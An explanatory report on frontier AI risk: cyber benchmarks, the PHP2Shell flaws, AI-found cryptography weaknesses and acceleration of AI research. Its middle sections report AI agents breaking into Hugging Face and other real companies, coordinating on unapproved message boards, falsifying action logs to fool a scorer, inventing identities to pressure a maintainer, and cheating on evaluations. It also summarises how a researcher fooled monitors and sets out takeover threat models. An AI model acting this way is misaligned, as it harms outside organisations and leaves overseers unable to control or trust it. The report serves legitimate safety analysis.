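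AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave it a head start. No security team was watching either, which is probably the biggest difference from a real attack. An agent that spends five hours moving through a company's machines leaves traces that a competent team might notice. But many hospitals and water companies have no such team on duty at night. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

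GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both GPT-6 models solved it every time. Success rates on long attacks tend to jump like this, as in the earlier example of a six-part project. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 72% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 97%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, but testers who record only complete solutions could still get very little warning of a jump.

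### Tests that no longer separate strong models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 Cybench capture-the-flag challenges, and it solved all of them in each of ten trials. Rathod (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the benchmark is "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models.

AISI's collection of shorter tasks has nearly reached the same point. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a time horizon only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task. This limit also makes the models look weaker than they are.

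Such a test can miss large differences in ability, as a calculation with the curve used for time horizons shows. If two hypothetical models had 50% horizons of 200 and 2,000 hours, with the same slope as in the earlier example (b = 0.7), and each attempted six 12-hour tasks, the weaker model would solve 5.7 on average and the stronger 6.0. A tester could easily mistake that gap for chance, even though one model's horizon is ten times as long as the other's.

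When people first compared GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview, the models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, this made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed the gap. They can still distinguish some newer models, as Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on both.

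Zero Energy may already have the same problem, since it cannot rank two models that both solve every run. It also cannot be used to compare the Mythos and GPT-6 families, because AISI had not published Zero Energy results for any Claude model by 1 December. AISI plans harder ranges with active defences, but building them takes time, and some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Scores are also harder to interpret when models cheat in tests or recognise that they are being tested.

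### Whether defenders gain as much

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. The owner has the advantages of full access to the code, permission to test it, and the ability to protect every user with one fix. Developers can also give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic does with *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers after the model reached the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

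There is good evidence that defenders are using these advantages. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If maintainers fix those flaws, attackers lose opportunities they might otherwise have had for years.

How much it helps for maintainers to find and fix flaws with AI depends on whether attackers would find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 95. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If those five are hard for any model to find, and the attacker has only a 2% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%. Models trained in similar ways probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the maintainers, but an attacker with a better model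 could still find flaws that the maintainers' model missed.

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. Large technology companies can do this in days, but a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to supply the fix and then for a quiet night to restart the machine. AI will probably make well-maintained software safer eventually. The dangerous period is before then, when attackers have the new tools and most organisations haven't yet installed the fixes.

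### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, researchers noticed several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, but the bugs remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits earlier in 2026. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in.

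AI mainly helped here by making it possible to exploit old bugs. Maintainers often postpone fixing bugs that look impossible to exploit, which is reasonable as long as attackers' skill stays about the same. When that skill rises suddenly, a backlog of these bugs can become dangerous even if the code hasn't changed.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months working with the biggest web hosts so that they could install fixes before the public release on 21 October. Word leaked early, though Whittaker says that the secrecy largely held. Website operators around the world and Japanese banks took services offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four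 days before the patches. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell followed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October. Later that month, the security commentator Sanabria wrote that attackers had got into decoy servers, but that no breach of a real organisation was known and the publicly circulating exploits did not seem to work. A brief, undated entry from the threat-tracking service OffSeq lists confirmed attacks on real systems, including devices made by Palo Alto Networks. If the entry is right, some damage came later, though still far short of a mass attack.

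By December people disagreed about whether this had been an emergency or an overreaction. The lack of a mass attack is consistent with either view. Whittaker attributes it partly to the coordinated release and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Such flaws are likely to become easier to exploit as models get better at writing exploits. Whittaker also notes that PHP's maintainers are receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same.

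PHP2Shell supports the third step of the argument, because one piece of software exposed a large share of the web. It partially supports the fourth, because some attackers struck before the patch was released and many servers still lacked it afterwards. It gives almost no support to the fifth, because people's survival doesn't depend on most websites, and much of the visible disruption came from operators switching off their own services.

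### The weaknesses in cryptography

Flaws in cryptography could be harder to repair than flaws in PHP. Cryptography lets a browser and a bank exchange messages that nobody else can read, and lets a phone check that an update really comes from its manufacturer. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a much faster solution, every system that uses the method has to change to another, which is more work than correcting one program. An attacker who recorded old messages may also be able to read them later.

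On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods.

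Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies did not name any algorithm. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, called the discovery new and valid but also saw no immediate threat. These judgements can all be true if the weaknesses make an attack much easier than people thought but still impractical today.

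Defenders have a large advantage because a replacement already exists. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, relies on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. Both companies have brought forward their own move to it from several years away to the first half of 2027. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already changing systems and could still test the new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is persuasive for organisations that can change quickly, but those with old equipment may take years. As the two companies noted, laboratories outside the US are also doing this research.

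Some AI developers were looking for such weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

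But this was research, not a standing evaluation, which has a fixed procedure and a result that triggers a decision. The five cyber capability evaluations that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5 include finding and exploiting software flaws, and AISI's ranges test whether a model can attack networks. A model could do badly on all of these and still be very good at mathematics. A benchmark with known answers could measure whether a model rediscovers old attacks on a cipher, but it could not include a weakness that nobody had found.

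A standing evaluation for this danger would have to repeat the open-ended search with each new model. Testers would spend a fixed budget attacking the algorithms that banks, hospitals and governments use, and would agree beforehand whom to tell about their findings and what result would delay release. The joint statement does not specify such a result. Outside evaluators could not easily run this evaluation themselves, because they would need long access to unreleased models, and companies grant that access voluntarily.

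## AI systems acting outside human control

In the attacks described so far, a person wants to do harm and an AI system helps. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Headlines called the agents "rogue", a word people use both for a program that deletes the wrong file and for one that ends human control.

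### From a mistake to a takeover

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow website load faster. The job could go wrong in at least five ways, ordered by how far the agent ends up outside anyone's control.

| Type | What the agent does | What has to be added to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Deletes a folder that looked unused | |
| Shortcut to a good score | Edits the speed test so that it reports a faster time | A route to the score that bypasses the work, taken even though the agent can state what people wanted |
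| Unauthorised action | Uses an engineer's password to move the site to another team's faster machine | A way across a boundary, with effects on systems or people outside the task |
| Rogue deployment | Keeps copies of itself running on that machine after the engineers think the job is over | Computing power that does not depend on the people responsible |
| Takeover | Spreads until people cannot remove it from systems they rely on | The strength to survive a determined shutdown, and control over things people need |

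Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent earns its score through a shortcut its engineers did not intend, such as editing a test so that it passes. Better information can correct a mistake but not reward hacking, because the agent already has the information. It may state plainly in its written reasoning what the engineers meant, just before it edits the test. Training that strengthens whatever earned the score can be expected to produce this behavior.

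An AI agent may take an unauthorised action for the same modest aim as a shortcut, but it must also be able to cross a boundary. Such actions therefore become more likely as agents get better at hacking and people give them more access. An agent may also cross a boundary because it wrongly concludes that it has permission. Forecasters should distinguish these mistakes from deliberate crossings, although the machine's owner may not care about the difference. More capable agents will probably make fewer mistakes, but they will be able to cross more boundaries.

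In an ordinary run, the developer supplies the computing power and can end the run whatever the agent has done. In a rogue deployment, agents no longer depend on the developer in this way. Such a deployment could still be small and short-lived, such as a few agents on a forgotten machine that someone later switches off, and a takeover would require far more. The agents would also need a reason to continue after their original task ended, but if power helps with almost any goal, an ordinary goal could be reason enough.

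### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, tried to work out how far along this scale the agents inside AI companies could have got in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

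METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents completing software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which a rogue deployment needs if anyone is looking for it.

To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from developers' published test results, private reports by the companies, and cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness, which is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. When tasks were hard, agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something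 egregious to gain long-term power.

Some of the evidence on opportunity came from an experiment in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher could plan in private, however, and monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the models of early 2026 would have found it very hard to do the same because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks, but this protection lasts only as long as models have to write down their plans.

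METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

Wiblin dropped some of this caution when he introduced an interview about the findings, telling listeners that models now had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments in pursuit of "their own independent goals". METR's evidence of motive mostly concerned agents trying to complete tasks they had been given. That motive might be enough for an agent to start a rogue deployment, for instance if it needed more computing power to finish a job, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would go to great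 lengths to keep one running.

The companies could not veto the published assessment, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But they could remove their own private information, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to removals. Any company could also withdraw without this being disclosed, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These terms probably made the assessment slightly more favorable to the companies.

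### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, one of the harder hacking benchmarks. Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent has to use one particular flaw in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's own account, published the same day, also covers the periods before and after the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) compared the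 two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training at OpenAI begin to use message boards that nobody has approved |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests, replaces the system and restarts |
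| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board to ask for help |
| 10–11 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face login credentials and then break in |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly |

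On 17 July, three days before finding that evidence, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its cyber filters switched off for the test.

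Roughly 1,200 agents found the new message board. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack. As the attack sped up on 11 July, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part, and newcomers usually joined the attack soon after finding the board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about an automated scorer that they believed would check their work. Early news coverage assumed that they wanted the answers to the test, but they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of finding one another. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they spent most of their effort looking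 for a way to fool it.

OpenAI was not using that kind of scorer. The agents could have submitted their flags at the start and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even for getting a good score.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited an interest in the scorer as a motive in their written reasoning. Two thirds also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, and about a fifth mentioned helping other agents. An AI system assigned these labels and the investigators had no time to check them carefully, but they are consistent with OpenAI's finding that the hardest 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

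The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents accepted experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One that still had a very large budget was reluctant at first, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. This is a likely explanation, but it was outside what the investigators had agreed to examine.

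Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the test. In their reasoning, the agents often described it as out of scope, and occasionally as unethical. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Another considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data. It put the idea to the board and dropped it when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. One agent refused to take part in the attack at all. Such restraint was rare. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

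Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained an entry that did not match what the agent had done. The entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, and were apparently meant to deceive the imagined scorer. The agents often reasoned about how to get round automated security checks, but their reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak.

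The legal consequences are still unsettled. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, asked why a developer should not pay for whatever its systems break, and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify.

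### What the investigators could not see

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first sets of data turned out to be incomplete. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing for their analysis that they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. They reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked a removal in the text.

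OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier message boards and the part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems that took place after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. They ruled out several others that arguably matter most for predicting the next incident: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

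Even within the agreed dates, the investigators had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the internal research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Many transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

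The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Findings that agents rarely did something are less reliable, because a few serious deceptions would be easy to miss in 1,300 very long transcripts, especially if the agents involved had also falsified the record.

### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The evaluation partner that built all four tests had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

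Anthropic (2026) published a longer analysis in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.
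- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns from earlier points in the transcript, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. By September it had partly withdrawn that account, largely because of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed the same computer output to copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more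 often, but behaved much the same until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the government testers at AISI, covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour,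 but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old public German-language wiki as a message board, and in May began making some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. After an initial scan, METR (2026) reported no evidence that agents in its own evaluations had hacked anyone outside them.

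### Bad tests or early loss of control

Some security specialists think these incidents reveal more about the tests than about the agents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about the attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar later drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure, that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome. Moody objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it treats software as a person and hides more important issues.

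Considerable evidence supports this reading. The testers had switched off the filters and told the agents to hack something. Many of the tasks were impossible, and computers that should have been offline were online. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. None of the incidents clearly amounted to a rogue deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, in runs OpenAI had started, and stopped when those runs ended.

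Bad test design cannot fully explain the harmful behavior, because some models behaved much worse than others in the same test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first that the setting was simulated, which was true, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

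AISI's results pose a similar problem for the sceptics. Its agents misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In some other runs, an error in the instructions left the agent with no legitimate way to succeed, but that might explain the misbehaviour only in those runs. Unclear instructions also can't explain the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended flaw.

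In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic came to attribute the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the two faults in its models. The sceptics' advice to isolate tests still holds, because isolation would have prevented the harm whatever was wrong with the model. The advice is less useful for agents doing ordinary work, which often need access to the internet and other people's systems.

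Cotra is much more alarmed. In a personal commentary on the investigation, Cotra felt that the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover from the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or peek at an answer file. Cotra expected that by about February 2027 the best agents would be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Cotra thinks the agents could then interfere with the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), called the behaviour "exactly what has been predicted".

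The agents showed several elements of loss of control. They sought credentials and infrastructure with no clear plan for using them, apparently because access might be useful. The theory of instrumental convergence describes this pattern, though here the goal was as trivial as a test score. Their projects also outlasted any single agent. The agent that started the board wrote up its findings for PHASEONE[big], which had a larger budget, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its conventions. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A group like this can pursue an aim for weeks without any single agent having to avoid shutdown.

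The number of agents matters too. Suppose that each agent has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting such a board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 98%

and after that the others need only find it. A tester who watched 200 isolated runs of the same model would have about a 4% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and a propensity evaluation usually involves far fewer.

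"More than halfway" is harder to accept, because nobody knows how much remains. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had made little effort to hide from people, and Wijk and colleagues traced their aims to the test. In AISI's worst case, the agent did try to deceive people by inventing identities and, when someone challenged it in public, by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI says it did this to complete its assigned task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own four cases. Stealth is therefore probably not the main thing missing. The Hugging Face agents had already falsified records that both people and scorers read, so they mostly lacked a reason to aim the deception at people. There is much less evidence that current training produces goals that outlast a task, and without such goals a rogue deployment would have little reason to defend itself.

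In the spring, METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Nothing in the Hugging Face incident contradicts that, but the conclusion looks somewhat less reassuring after July because it depends on someone starting an investigation. OpenAI had looked into its agents' activity on 5 July, replaced the affected system and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents had a new message board running the next day. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents had done it.

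## AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Delays like that matter more when AI research moves faster, because a company may already be using a model to build the next one before it understands the first model's faults.

Faster AI research could lead to catastrophe indirectly, by shortening the time people have to find and fix every other danger. Suppose a new kind of fault takes 18 months to understand and fix, and a developer produces a much stronger generation of models every 12 months. The fix arrives one and a half generations late. If research runs four times as fast and a generation takes three months, the same fix arrives six generations late. Some work on fixes would speed up too, but AI can't do much to speed up passing a new law or replacing the old machines in a hospital.

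METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement about the same concern. The statement, reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

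### The feedback argument and its bottlenecks

The fear of runaway AI progress rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. If any link is weak enough, the loop fades out.

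Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next four take 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months, so five generations arrive in about 31 months instead of 60. But ideas also get harder to find. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. In general, generation n takes

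12 × (d/s)^(n−1) months

where s is the factor by which each generation speeds up research and d is the factor by which the work grows. Progress accelerates only while s is greater than d. Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement were partly about d, and partly about slow steps that hold up everything else.

The effect of slow steps is easy to calculate. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by

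1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If automation makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Making that 80% infinitely fast would raise the factor only to 5. Automating another 15% of the work, at the same tenfold speed, would raise it to 6.9. The overall speedup therefore eventually depends most on the tasks that aren't automated. In AI research, these might include deciding which question is worth asking, or waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips.

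This formula assumes that nothing can substitute for the slow part, which is probably too strict. A team with ten times the labour and the same chips could plan its experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour then gives about 3.2 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives 10 times. Progress can keep increasing without limit, but each addition of labour contributes less than the last.

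Davidson thinks recent evidence from Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in speed, rules out the strictest bottleneck views. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later, or that some new methods can only be discovered by training at larger scales. But even without runaway acceleration, he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster. That would leave people less time to respond, and he doubts they could handle it.

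### From human times to a time horizon

The best-known measure of how close agents are to doing such work alone is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to do each task as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. If there is no reliable human time for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate.

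Next, METR tunes the agent's scaffold on a small practice set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Software and people check the runs for cheating and for agents that ran out of budget. METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier and reads off the 50% and 80% points. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

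Automating a research department would require AI to succeed at its tasks far more than 50% of the time. On the invented curve from earlier, which has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the 99% horizon is only about 5 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It argues that the 99% horizon probably grows at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. That may be right, but the actual length of the 99% horizon is still unknown.

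### GPT-5.6 Sol

This method can fail when a model cheats, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

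| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating runs had removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR found most informative.

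A hypothetical example shows how the same runs can produce such different horizon estimates. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 30-hour tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 80% if they count as successes. On a curve with the same slope as before, these rates give horizons of about 7.5, 30 and 120 hours.

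When an agent cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving the run out keeps only the tasks on which the agent did not cheat, and those may be the easier ones.

METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied on evidence from outside the test: other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend in AI ability. Relying on the trend is also a problem for this particular risk, because the danger is that AI progress will depart from its trend.

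### Criticisms of the method

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the results do little to constrain the fitted curve, as with AISI's six longest cyber tasks.

A related weakness is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the task set had about six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its score by training on such contests without making the model generally more capable. METR (2026) in effect responded with a larger set of tasks in January. It recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But only five of the 31 long tasks in the new set had measured human times.

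A third criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with records of what agents accomplish inside two companies. At 80% success, the horizon inferred from a model's benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times the one Google found. He also found that the gap was growing. Much of this criticism applies to other people's extrapolations from METR's chart, because the high figures came from converting scores on another index into hours. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on jobs its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

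METR accepts much of the point. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The human times also reflect how long a newcomer would take. Someone who knows the codebase might finish a "2-hour" task in much less than 2 hours, so an agent with a 2-hour horizon can't necessarily replace 2 hours of that person's work. METR's *Notes*, a collection of shorter findings, adds that software project maintainers would reject about half of the agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

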